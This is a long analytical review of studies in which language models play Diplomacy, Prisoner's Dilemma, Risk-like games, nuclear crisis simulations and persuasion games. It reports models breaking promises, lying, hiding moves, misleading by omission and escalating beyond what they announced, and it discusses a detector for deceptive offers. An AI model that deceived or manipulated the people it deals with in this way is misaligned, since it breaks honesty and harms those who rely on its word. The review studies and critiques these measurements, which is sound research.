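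There is decent evidence that some differences between models are stable. OpenAI's model cooperated more often than Google's in all seven tournaments, across two generations of models. GPT-4o-mini forgave betrayals more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash in every tournament they both played.

The absolute cooperation rates are much less stable. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time when the match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, 77% when the chance was 25%, and 2% when it was 75%. GPT-4o-mini's rates at the same three settings were 88%, 87% and 96%.

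Gemini's change makes sense given the payoffs. Against an opponent that cooperates until betrayed and then always defects, always cooperating earns an average of 3/(1 − δ) points and always defecting earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the chance that another round follows. These averages ignore the tournament's 30-round cap. If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14. At 25%, cooperating still earns more, 12 points to 8, but at 75% defecting earns more, 5.3 points to 4.

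Gemini 2.5 Flash may be less ruthless than it looks and just better at working out when cooperation is to its advantage. GPT-4o-mini's generosity in the shortest matches could come from a kind disposition or a failure to follow the incentives. One of its explanations cites the 75% chance of the game ending, then gives building trust as the reason to cooperate. That looks more like a mistake than a principle, but one explanation isn't enough to be sure.

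The design is also limited in that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of the four main conditions only once and included Claude in only one tournament.

Anthropic's models show why it's risky to infer how a model will talk in a seven-player game from its moves in a two-player one. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving model in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest share of peaceful messages in Yao and colleagues' game. On Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* page, the makers of the program that Duffy and colleagues used wrote that Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing. A press account of the same games, Xataka On's *A programmer had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI models play*, called Claude 4 Opus a self-destructive pacifist and described OpenAI's o3 as Machiavellian.

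Those are impressions from exhibition games, although Duffy and colleagues' measurements give some support to the one about Claude 4 Opus. It was the only model whose opinion of the other powers didn't fall steeply as it gained supply centres. Still, these three Claude models seem quite different from one another, so a company's earlier models are a poor guide to how its next one will negotiate.

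### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Yao and colleagues' count of peaceful and hostile messages with 2026 models. The evidence on whether newer models favor peace or conflict comes from other games and measures.

The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). In 21 one-on-one games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

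Payne calls Claude a "calculating hawk", Gemini a "madman" and GPT-5.2 "Jekyll and Hyde", because GPT-5.2 was restrained until it faced a deadline. Each model filled only 14 seats, including two in a game against itself. Claude reached the level of using tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of them, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9, which is too close to rank them with confidence. Claude stands out more for threats, reaching the level of threatening a strategic nuclear strike in 9 seats, compared with 5 for GPT-5.2 and 4 for Gemini. It never chose all-out nuclear war, which Gemini did once.

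Regardless of ranking, no model chose any of the ladder's eight ways to make concessions in any game. The most peaceful action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up only 6.9% of all actions.

Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) cautioned that the scenarios were extreme and that the models weren't the companies' best. The games also had only two players, so they had none of the alliances that most of the talk in Diplomacy is about.

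Payne sees striking parallels with how the models played the Prisoner's Dilemma in earlier work. GPT-5.2's restraint without a deadline does resemble the cooperation of the OpenAI models in that game. The parallel is hard to see for Claude, which was the most forgiving player there but became hawkish here.

*Age of LLM*, which had 15 models play one-on-one with optional messages, also reports that models have stable "personas" in how they write, for example in how courteous their opening messages are. But a model's position on the board also matters. Of the messages losing players sent near the end, 28% contained threats the sender could not carry out, and players almost never conceded gracefully. A model that often lost could therefore rank as hostile even if it opened every game politely.

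Newer models look much friendlier in a game where they can make deals. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a four-player game based on Risk, in which players negotiate privately and can send troops to support one another. The agents ran on six models from the Gemini, GPT and Grok families, including GPT-5.2. People also played, each against three agents, and the researchers compared the human players with agents that started from the same positions.

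| | People | All six models together | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

(The paper's introduction gives the first figure for people as 73.5%.) The agents agreed to nearly everything and promised troops about six times as often as people did. Gemini 3.1 Pro was even more agreeable than the average agent. It's the only model with separate figures for these measures, so the other models can't be ranked on them.

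Some of this agreeableness may come from the instructions, which tell the agents to form alliances and propose mutually beneficial deals. An agreeable agent can also provoke conflict. In one game that O'Neill and colleagues describe, the Yellow player allied with both Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green. A record of completed deals would make Yellow look very cooperative, even though it had instigated an attack on its own ally.

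## Do peaceful words lead to peaceful moves?

A player that offers a truce may already be planning to attack, the other player may ignore the offer, or one of them may break the truce after both agree. Researchers can compare the offer with the sender's private strategy, the recipient's response, or the sender's next orders, but only those orders show whether the sender kept its word. In Duffy and colleagues' games, models kept most of their promises to leave other players alone and broke most of their promises to help them.

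### Messages and private strategies

In the game that Yao and colleagues annotated, each model wrote a private strategy in every round of negotiation, and the annotator judged whether each message fitted that strategy. The six models' scores ranged from 0.982 for DeepSeek-R1 to a perfect score for o1.

A message can count as aligned with a model's strategy even if it is a lie, because the strategy itself can be deceptive. Each model describes its approach to each power, and the prompt gives "alliance, deception, etc." as possible answers. If Russia's strategy is to keep Germany calm until Russia can take Berlin, then telling Germany "I want nothing but peace in the Baltic" counts as aligned because it serves that strategy.

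Yao and colleagues give an example of a mismatch in which a player plans to avoid any moves against Germany but proposes attacking it. The player could be careless, or could be lying to somebody who wants Germany attacked. Lies can therefore raise or lower the score.

The test is also easy to pass, because the model writes its strategy and messages in a single response and strategies can be very broad. In the printed example, Austria plans to secure its borders through alliances with Germany and possibly France, stay neutral towards Russia and counter any Italian aggression. Almost any friendly message to Germany would fit this plan. The scores do show that the models' messages followed from their plans, whatever those plans were.

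### Proposals and responses

The acceptance rate is the share of a model's proposals that rivals accepted, according to the annotator. It was 67% for o1, 48% for o1-preview, 44% for GPT-4-turbo, 42% for DeepSeek-R1, 41% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 37% for GPT-4o.

Yao and colleagues take a high acceptance rate as a sign of persuasiveness. It could also mean that a model's proposals require very little of the other side. For example, England and Turkey start at opposite ends of the board, so neither gives up anything by agreeing to a truce. Peaceful messages don't seem to be enough to win acceptance, since GPT-4o had the second most peaceful messages and the lowest acceptance rate.

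The paper also describes two rules for acceptance. Under the written definition, a recipient accepts a proposal if its next message confirms or doesn't contest the proposal. But the annotator also sees the recipient's orders, which can contradict that message.

In their opening exchange, for example, Austria and Germany agreed that Germany would move into Silesia to contain Russia, but Germany didn't make the move. The annotator marked Austria's original proposal as not accepted because Germany's orders did nothing about Russia. From the messages alone, it could easily have concluded that Germany had accepted.

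The other orders are just as hard to interpret. Germany ordered its Berlin army to support the fleet in Kiel just as the fleet was leaving for Denmark, so the order had no effect. Austria moved one army into Galicia, on Russia's border, which does help contain Russia. It moved another into Tyrolia, next to Munich, which Germany had just left empty. Italy is the more likely reason for that move, since Tyrolia also borders Venice and Austria's private strategy mentions Italian aggression, but a suspicious reader could see it as the start of a betrayal.

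Joint attacks were also rare in Yao and colleagues' other games. They tested o1, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo in 12 games with negotiation, each with two to five agents. The models gave 1,424 orders to support their own attacks and only 42 to support another power's. Nine of those 42 succeeded. In the matching games without negotiation, the models gave 1,198 orders to support their own attacks and 26 to support another power's.

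Negotiation raised the share of support that went to other powers' attacks from about 2% to 3%. These figures understate cooperation because they leave out help with defence, but they are still very low for models that spent three rounds a turn discussing alliances.

### Promises and orders

Duffy and colleagues checked whether players did what they themselves had promised. They analysed eight games per model, with the tested model playing France, and used two GPT-4o judges. The first judge found promises in France's messages and sorted them into four kinds:

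- defence, such as a non-aggression pact
- neutrality, or staying out of a conflict
- offence, or joining an attack
- support for another player's unit

When there were several possible promises, the researchers selected the one the judge was most confident about. The second judge compared that promise with France's orders in the same turn. It could label the promise broken if France attacked, helped someone else attack, or failed to do what it had promised.

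The average betrayal rate, the share of promises a model broke, ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. The rate varied more with the kind of promise than with the model. The four models broke 60% to 78% of their promises of offence and support, 19% to 49% of their promises of defence, and 10% to 30% of their promises of neutrality.

Grouping these into promises of peace and promises of help, weighted by how often each model made them, gives the following rates:

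| Model | Broken promises of peace (defence, neutrality) | Broken promises of help (offence, support) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 13% | 62% |
| Mistral-Small | 26% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 67% |
| Kimi-K2 | 36% | 63% |

Peaceful words usually led to peaceful moves, at least in the same turn. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Kimi-K2 broke promises of help at about the same rate, but Kimi-K2 broke promises of peace at nearly three times Gemini-2.5-Flash's rate. Kimi-K2 also promised far more attacks, and models tend to break those promises. This explains little of the gap between the two models' betrayal rates. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini-2.5-Flash, its betrayal rate would have fallen only from 51% to 48%.

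Looking at one turn at a time misses slow betrayals. Kimi-K2 invaded Italy a year and a half after the ultimatum that Italy had obeyed, so this method wouldn't count the invasion as a breach of the original deal.

### Lies, changed plans and mistakes

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand strategic tradeoffs, keeping promises that are easy to keep and breaking those that would limit their freedom. That may be part of the explanation, but promises of help are also much harder to carry out.

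A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and many of the models, especially the smaller ones, gave hold orders more than half the time. To keep a promise of support, a player needs a unit in the right place and an order that matches the ally's move exactly. The prompt listed the ways a model's own units could support each other, but the model had to work out from the map how to support another player's units.

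The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. These errors are too few to explain why the models broke most of their promises of help, unless errors were much more common in orders to support allies. They may have been, since 33 of the 42 attempts to support allies in Yao and colleagues' games failed, but some of those may have been valid orders that an enemy cut.

Models may also break promises because they forget them. After the talks, each model wrote a summary for its diary and was warned that it wouldn't see the full negotiation log when it chose its orders. If it left a promise out of the summary, it could easily leave it out of the orders too.

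The judges' instructions probably inflate the betrayal rates. The first judge counts suggestions that begin with "Let's" as promises. If France says "Let's attack Germany together" and England refuses, France betrays nobody by not attacking, but the second judge could record a failure to act. Conditional promises have the same problem. The second judge's prompt includes the promises and the actions that followed, but not the replies, so it may not show whether the other side met the condition.

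Duffy and colleagues tested reliability by running GPT-4o on 50 messages at three randomness settings. The runs agreed 84% of the time, with a moderate kappa of 0.5. Two judges would get the same figures if each put 20 of 100 messages in the smaller category but only 12 of those messages were the same. The test compares GPT-4o with itself, so it can't show whether a person would agree with it. Because the test used messages, it probably measured how consistently GPT-4o finds promises more than how consistently it decides whether France kept them.

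Judging errors matter most for the lowest rates of broken promises. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored about 10% for promises of neutrality, but it could have kept every one and still got that score if the second judge wrongly called one kept promise in ten broken. Errors of that size couldn't produce rates above 60%.

Even a correctly labelled broken promise is a lie only if the player didn't mean to keep it when making it. The diary could help show this, because models noted their intentions in it. If France promises England support and then writes in its diary that it won't give it, the promise was probably a lie. If France writes that it will give the support but leaves it out of its orders, a mistake or a late change of plan is more likely. The betrayal rates don't use this evidence. The second judge labels the context of each betrayal, for example as opportunistic or under pressure, but its prompt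 includes no diary entries.

### How often people lie

For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov, Cheng and colleagues collected twelve games of Diplomacy in which human players marked whether each message they sent contained a lie. In *Should I Trust You?* (2025), Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues reuse these games and count 842 lies in 17,289 messages, or about 5%.

That 5% is not directly comparable with the models' betrayal rates of 35% to 51%, because it is a share of all human messages, while the betrayal rates are shares of promises. If a fifth of the human messages contained promises, and every lie was a false promise, people would have lied in 25% of their promises. The human figure also leaves out promises that players made sincerely and later broke. A fair comparison would require running the same promise tracker on the human games.

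### What people write before a betrayal

Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, studied 249 online games between people, with 145,000 messages. They identified friendships from players' orders, not their messages. Two players counted as friends if they had supported each other's units at least twice in a row over at least three seasons (half-years of the game). A friendship counted as ending in betrayal if it ended in at least two hostile acts, and the betrayer was whoever attacked first. They matched each betrayal with a friendship of similar length, at a similar stage of the game, that did not end in betrayal.

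Before they attacked, betrayers wrote more positively than players whose friendships lasted. They also used planning words such as "next" and "thereafter" less often than their victims did. In one game, Austria answered Germany's plan for the coming year with "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through" and then invaded Germany.

Niculae and colleagues suggest that betrayers may be overcompensating for what they are about to do. A simpler explanation for the lack of planning is that a player who expects to attack next year has less reason to plan that year with an ally.

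As the attack approached, betrayers became less polite but remained positive, while their victims became more polite and made more requests. The direction of causation isn't clear. The betrayer may have stopped trying to be polite, or the victim's demands may have helped end the friendship.

These signs are weak. A classifier that used them predicted whether a friendship would end in betrayal with 57% accuracy, compared with 52% for chance. It still did better than the victims, who by definition had not expected the attack. This small effect is consistent with the later finding that negotiation messages do little to help language models predict Diplomacy orders.

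Results from human players are a reason to interpret a model's peace-to-conflict ratio with caution. Among established allies, the player who sent the warmest messages was slightly more likely to be the one about to attack. Nobody knows whether models do the same, but a researcher could find out from the messages and orders in Duffy and colleagues' logs.

### Detecting deceptive offers

Since tone reveals so little, Wongkamjan and colleagues looked at what each player would gain from a lie. Their detector, CTRL-D, extracts the orders that a message proposes for both sides. It then uses part of Cicero, Meta's program that plays Diplomacy at a human level, to estimate how good different combinations of orders would be for each player.

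Suppose Austria asks Italy to support an attack and promises something in return. CTRL-D calculates three values:

- **Bait** is how much Italy would gain by going along with the proposal instead of following its own plan, if Austria kept its promise.
- **Switch** is how much worse off Italy would be if it went along and Austria broke its promise.
- **Edge** is how much Austria would gain from Italy going along, if Austria followed its own plan all the while.

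In the paper's notation, *u* is the estimated value to a player, *â* is the action that the message proposes and *a* is what the player would otherwise do. With Italy as *i* and Austria as *j*, the three values are:

Bait = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ)

Switch = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ)

Edge = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

An offer looks suspicious when all three are high. A small neural network uses all three and the wording of the message to determine whether to flag the offer.

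In a test on 1,000 messages from the human games, 80 of them lies, CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies. It missed the other 61 lies. Two-thirds of those contained no proposed orders for it to analyse, so a player who lied about their feelings or made a false excuse usually went undetected.

They also gave a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, the message, the board and Cicero's prediction of the sender's orders, and asked whether the message was deceptive. It flagged 45.5% of all messages and caught 55% of the lies. Only 9.5% of the flagged messages were lies, barely better than the 8% expected from flagging at random. The model tended to treat any difference between a proposal and Cicero's prediction as deceit, although a Diplomacy player usually has several reasonable moves. Much stronger models now exist and might do better.

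In CTRL-D's one false alarm, Germany offered Russia a deal, could have profited from breaking it, and kept it anyway. The three values measure how tempting a lie would be, so they can also flag honest players.

In a second test, on games between people and Cicero, human reviewers compared the flagged proposals with the senders' final orders and confirmed about 73% as deceptive. The first test's figure was 95%, but it came from only 20 cases, so the true figure there could have been 75%. The reviewers were also looking for broken commitments, so they could have counted some changes of plan as deception.

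### Newer models

Promises are much easier to find in Payne's nuclear crisis games, because each model announced its next action before secretly choosing one. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 took the action they had announced in 72% to 75% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 50%.

Claude's average doesn't show that its reliability depended on the stakes. It was reliable while the stakes were low, but once a crisis turned nuclear, 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. An opponent who had learned to trust Claude early on would then have underestimated how aggressively it would act. Gemini went further than it had announced at every level, so its opponents had less reason to trust it from the start.

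A mismatch between a model's words and the outcome can come from the simulation rather than the model's choice. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered an expanded nuclear campaign, and an accident built into the simulation turned it into all-out nuclear war. The order was already a drastic escalation, but GPT-5.2 didn't choose all-out war, so comparing its announcement with the outcome would overstate the mismatch it was responsible for.

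Words and moves match better in some repeated games that reward cooperation. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents exchanged public messages and kept private logs. GPT-5 mini cited an earlier exchange of cooperative signals and moves as its reason to keep cooperating, and wrote that repeating its message would "sustain reciprocity". Its private reasoning, message and move were all cooperative. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, four small models cooperated more when they could exchange messages.

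Players can also mislead without making any promise. In *Age of LLM*, they announced 41% of their tank production and 22% of their attacks, but only 14% of the silos they built for strategic weapons. They may have been hiding the other silos or may have forgotten to mention them. A betrayal rate would not count either case, because not mentioning a silo breaks no promise.

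## Does mentioning another player's view show understanding of it?

In the game that Yao and colleagues annotated, Claude 3.5 Haiku acknowledged another player's viewpoint or needs in 47% of its messages, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 21%.

| Model | Perspective-taking rate | Peace-to-conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.45 | 2.76 |
| o1-preview | 0.44 | 2.04 |
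| o1 | 0.33 | 9.26 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 3.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.21 | 0.95 |

Chance alone could explain the differences between the top three models, but not the gap between Haiku and DeepSeek-R1. However, all the rates come from one game.

Haiku had the highest perspective-taking rate and the lowest peace ratio. o1 was by far the most peaceful model but acknowledged other players' views in only a third of its messages. A model that often mentions what other players want can still make hostile proposals. For example, a message asking Italy to attack Austria is more persuasive if it mentions what Italy has to fear from Austria.

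The rates at which models acknowledged others' views in Diplomacy also don't match their results in Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own and have to work out what their partners know. Averaged over games with two to five players, o1 scored 15 points out of 25, DeepSeek-R1 11.6, GPT-4-turbo 5.5, GPT-4o 5.2 and Haiku 3. DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged others' views least often, scored almost four times as high as Haiku, which did so most often. Haiku's low score doesn't prove that it misread its partners, because Hanabi also takes memory and planning, and Haiku was weak at planning generally. But the score doesn't support the idea that Haiku understood other players unusually well.

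### What one message can show

Suppose Italy writes to Austria on the first turn, "I know you're worried about Russia moving into Galicia, so I'll stay out of Tyrolia and you can send your Vienna army east." An annotator would count this as perspective-taking, but that wouldn't show how much Italy understands.

When Italy tells Austria that it knows Austria is worried about Russia, it could be using a polite formula. Austria usually has reason to worry about Russia, so Italy could write this without looking at the board. Italy's other messages would help show whether it has considered Austria's position. If it also tells England and France that it knows they are worried about Russia, whatever their situation, it is probably just being polite.

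Italy might instead have a correct account of what Austria wants. To check this, a researcher needs Austria's private strategy from the same round. If Austria wrote that its main fear was an Italian attack on Trieste, Italy's account was wrong, even if its message sounded considerate. The players in Yao and colleagues' study wrote such strategies, but the annotator saw only the sender's strategy.

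Mentioning Austria's view does not show that Italy can predict Austria's moves. To show that, Italy would have to write down its predictions before orders are revealed, for example that the army in Vienna will move to Galicia. Over many turns, those predictions would also have to be right more often than always guessing Austria's most common move.

The hardest thing to show is that Italy changed its plan because of what it understood. Its orders alone can't show this, since it might have stayed out of Tyrolia anyway. A researcher could replay the turn with an Austria that fears Italy instead of Russia and see whether Italy's orders change. This would take several replays of each version, because a model can give different orders each time.

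An agent can have some of these abilities without the others. It might predict Austria's move from the board without knowing what Austria fears, or describe Austria's fears accurately and then ignore them. Yao and colleagues observed that most of their models stuck to simple communication patterns and didn't change strategy after betrayals or when new alliances formed. This is only an impression, since they give no figures, but it suggests that many of the acknowledgements had little effect on the players' plans.

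### Predicting a move without using the prediction

*Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. Riemer and colleagues argue that most tests measure only prediction. Testers can usually assume that a person who predicts a move will take it into account, but Riemer and colleagues think this assumption is unsafe for language models.

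Their simplest test is Rock, Paper, Scissors. The model plays 100 rounds against an opponent that makes the same choice every time. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measure regret, which is how far the model falls short of the best possible play:

Regret per round = (best possible total − actual total) ÷ number of rounds

A player who always plays Paper against an opponent that always plays Rock has a regret of 0. A player who chooses at random against the same opponent earns nothing on average and has a regret of 1.

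| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 70B predicted almost every move but still played about as well as someone choosing at random. This may be partly because the researchers used separate prompts for predictions and moves, so the model's prediction wasn't in the prompt when it chose a move. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may have no trouble with such a simple opponent. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat accurate prediction as proof of adaptation. The same caution applies to GPT-6-Sol's forecasts of Diplomacy orders, because the model wasn't asked to play in that test.

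In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in GPT-4 and a way to narrow it. They used a coordination game in which two players each choose between two options, such as football and ballet. If both choose the same option, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose differently, neither gets any points. People often solve this by taking turns.

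GPT-4 played ten rounds with a partner that alternated between the options. It chose its own favourite every time, so the two coordinated in only half the rounds. That gives GPT-4 50 points and its partner 35, whereas each would have had 85 if GPT-4 had followed the partner's pattern. Selfishness doesn't explain GPT-4's choices, because they lowered its own score too. A failure to see the pattern doesn't explain them either, because Akata and colleagues checked that GPT-4 could predict the other player's choices.

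GPT-4 coordinated better when it was asked to predict the other player's choice before making its own, a method called social chain-of-thought. In games with people, the same prompt led to more successful coordination and more joint cooperation, and participants more often believed they were playing with a human. GPT-4 evidently had the ability already but needed a prompt to use it.

Yao and colleagues' prompt asks every Diplomacy player to assess its rivals' intentions, so a model that does this well may simply be following instructions. This makes it harder to compare Diplomacy agents.

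### Finding out what someone wants

In most of these games the model had all the information it needed, but in a negotiation it often has to ask for it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, designed a persuasion game to test whether models ask for the information they need.

The persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things that the target may like, dislike or not care about. In one scenario, the proposals are AI policies that affect safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The persuader can't lie, but can choose what to reveal.

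In every game, the persuader can win the target over by revealing two particular facts. The target keeps its original choice if the persuader reveals nothing, and switches to another proposal the persuader doesn't want if the persuader reveals everything. Revealing facts at random works at most about 7.5% of the time.

The target was a computer program that answered questions truthfully, accepted what it was told as true and ignored rhetoric. The persuader could see the target's information and preferences in one condition, but had to ask about them in the other.

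When the target's views were visible, o1-preview succeeded in 78% of games and people in 22%. When those views were hidden, people succeeded in 29%, and o1-preview did no better than the 10% the researchers allowed for chance. The paper reports that o1-preview was 11 percentage points behind people, but its other figures imply a gap of 19. Some of the 124 human participants never persuaded the target, while others succeeded every time.

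o1-preview mostly failed because it talked before it asked. It revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. The models asked about everything the target knew and wanted in at most 23% of hidden games, compared with about 40% for people. People's success also rose as the conversation went on, from nothing after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight, while the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

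Moore and colleagues then tested changes to the hidden version. A hint that the persuader might want to ask questions did little. An example of a successful game raised o1-preview's success to 60%, and a version that made it choose explicitly between asking and revealing on each turn raised it to 80%. They ran only 20 games of each version, but the improvements are large. o1-preview could use the target's views when it had them and could learn them when the format led it to ask, so its failures seem to have come more from not asking than from being unable to reason about the answers.

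A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested OpenAI's o3 on the same game and then replaced the program with people. Some played a role with assigned values, and others used their own values.

| Target | Target's views | Success of human persuaders | Success of o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Visible | 22% | 65% |
| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
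| Person with assigned values | Visible | 35% | 66% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| Person with their own values | Visible | 54% | 94% |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |

o3 was hopeless at persuading the program when it had to find out what the program wanted, but it did at least as well as human persuaders when the target was a person. It didn't do this by asking more. With role-playing targets whose views were hidden, it asked only 0.4 questions per game, compared with 1.6 for human persuaders, and revealed more than twice as many facts. Moore and colleagues calculate that what o3 revealed in those games would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time.

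People are easier to persuade than the program, partly because they volunteer what they want, for example by asking which option is best for the environment. When two options looked equally good, the program kept its original choice, while a person might do the persuader a favour. People may also respond to rhetoric.

The results with people are less certain than those with the program. The differences between o3 and human persuaders in the hidden conditions could be chance, and o3's 94% comes from only 18 games. The researchers also excluded about half the games, mainly because targets' first choices didn't fit their values. But the program puts persuaders who rely on ordinary conversational cues at a disadvantage. Moore and colleagues accept that o3's failure could reflect trouble with planning or memory rather than a lack of any model of other minds.

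In Diplomacy, the player controlling Germany often says they are afraid of Russia. A model that replies "I understand you're afraid of Russia" gets the perspective-taking label by repeating what it just read. A better test would count how often a player asks about a rival's aims before making an offer, and check whether the offer depends on the answer.

### Measuring understanding across whole games

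More recently, *Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) made prediction part of the game. In each round, players talk in pairs, privately predict what every other player will do, and then act. Eight models, including GPT-5 and Kimi-K2, played 928 matches across five games, with two to five players per match. The games include a simplified Diplomacy without a board, in which players with limited ammunition try to be the last one standing, and a game about sharing a resource without using it up.

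This produces separate measures of several things that a perspective-taking label runs together:

- Theory of mind is how accurately a player predicts the others' actions.
- Transparency is how accurately the others predict that player's actions.
- Influence is how much a player's conversation affects another player's reasoning and decisions, which an LLM judge rates from 0 to 3.
- Learning is how well a player draws lessons from earlier rounds, which the judge rates on the same scale.

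The learning score comes closest to showing that a player changed its plan, because the judge sees the player's private reasoning and actions over the whole game. But it is less reliable than the prediction score, which compares a forecast with a recorded move. When Shoresh and colleagues had a second LLM repeat the ratings, the two judges gave the same score 54% of the time and were within one point of each other 81% of the time. The 81% isn't very impressive on a four-point scale, since two judges picking scores at random would be within one point 62.5% of the time.

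The models had somewhat stable profiles. The average correlation between the same model's measures in different games was 0.27, compared with −0.05 between different models in the same game. Prediction accuracy was one of the weakest indicators of success, weaker than influence and transparency.

How accurately a model predicts depends partly on its opponents, because it will look perceptive if it faces players who do the same thing every round. Every player also has to make predictions before acting, so the games can't show how often models would think about the others unprompted. Akata and colleagues' results suggest that predicting first may also change how models play.

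*MINDGAMES*, a competition that shares its name with Moore and colleagues' persuasion game, was much larger. *MINDGAMES* (2026) covers 944 agents from 76 teams and 29,571 games. The agents played four games that seem to require an understanding of other players:

- Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops between battlefields
- a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma with messages
- Codenames, in which a player gives one-word clues that a teammate must interpret
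- Secret Mafia, in which a hidden minority tries to avoid detection

A high rank didn't always mean that an agent understood the others. In the final stage, half of the Secret Mafia games contained at least one invalid move. The top-ranked small agent made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129. Games that ended early because of an error lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game. Much of that agent's success may have come from following the rules while other players broke them.

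Colonel Blotto had far fewer errors, so its rankings are easier to interpret, but winning required little understanding. One team won 78% of its games with a network of only 6.8 million parameters, using language models to train the network but not to choose its moves. An agent can learn which allocations usually win without representing what its opponent believes.

Telling a model to reason about other players can make it play worse if it reasons badly, because it then acts on its own mistakes. This complicates the good results from asking GPT-4 to predict first. One team gave its model an extra layer for remembering events and deducing who was who in Secret Mafia, and its win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the model on a stronger model's examples, it won 45% of its games with the same design. Another team saw a similar result when it added a memory module to an 8-billion-parameter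 model.

### How people show that they understand

Human players acknowledge each other's concerns in ways that a search for "I understand" would miss. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* compares how models and people write in the same situations. The researchers took 1,000 rounds of negotiation from human games, gave a model one player's position and the conversation so far, and had it reply to the other player's last message. An LLM annotator then checked each reply for eight tactics. The researchers calculated how often each model used each tactic per sentence and measured the distance between those rates and the human rates.

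Of the three models compared, Magistral, which has 24 billion parameters, wrote most like people, and a version of Llama 3 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning wrote least like them, so training for maths and code may do little for negotiating style. All three fell short on reassurance and sharing personal thoughts. Reassurance means supporting the recipient about their position in the game, which is hard to do convincingly without some idea of what worries them. Sharing personal thoughts means revealing opinions or feelings, which helps the recipient understand the sender.

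The researchers then trained the models on 18,420 human messages from rounds in which players went on to gain supply centres. This narrowed the overall gap, especially for rapport, compliments and apologies. The gaps in reassurance and personal thoughts were more persistent.

Annotators agreed least on the personal thoughts tactic, so the evidence for that gap is weaker than the evidence for reassurance, which was easier to label. But neither result shows that the models failed to understand their partners. A model could correctly identify what Austria fears without reassuring it. Training on human messages could also teach a model to sound reassuring without improving its understanding of the board. The study measured only the wording of replies, and the trained models didn't play any games.

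### Fair deals and manipulation

If Italy correctly predicts that Austria's army in Vienna will move east, it can offer to stay out of Tyrolia, which gives Austria the security it wants and leaves Italy free to act elsewhere, or it can march into Tyrolia while the army is away. Italy could send Austria the same message in either case.

In Akata and colleagues' coordination game, predicting the partner's choice made it possible for both players to do better. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers told GPT-4 that its partner would defect once and cooperate the rest of the time. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which was the best use of what it had been told but came entirely at its partner's expense. With the game's payoffs, that gives GPT-4 95 points and its partner 5, while cooperating after the first round would have given each of them 77.

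When the researchers pointed out that other players sometimes make mistakes, however, GPT-4 began cooperating again after a defection. Considering the other player made it more forgiving when that player might have made a mistake, but more exploitative when that player wouldn't retaliate.

Moore and colleagues' game rewards manipulation more directly. A persuader wins by getting the target to choose a proposal it would reject if it knew all the facts. So when people did better against the program in the hidden condition, they were partly doing better at misleading by omission. The targets didn't always lose out, though. When people played the target with assigned values, their final choice was never worse for them than the one the program would have made from the same information, and in 19% of games it was better. Some games had an outcome that suited both sides more than the target's original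 choice, and a cooperative conversation helped them find it.

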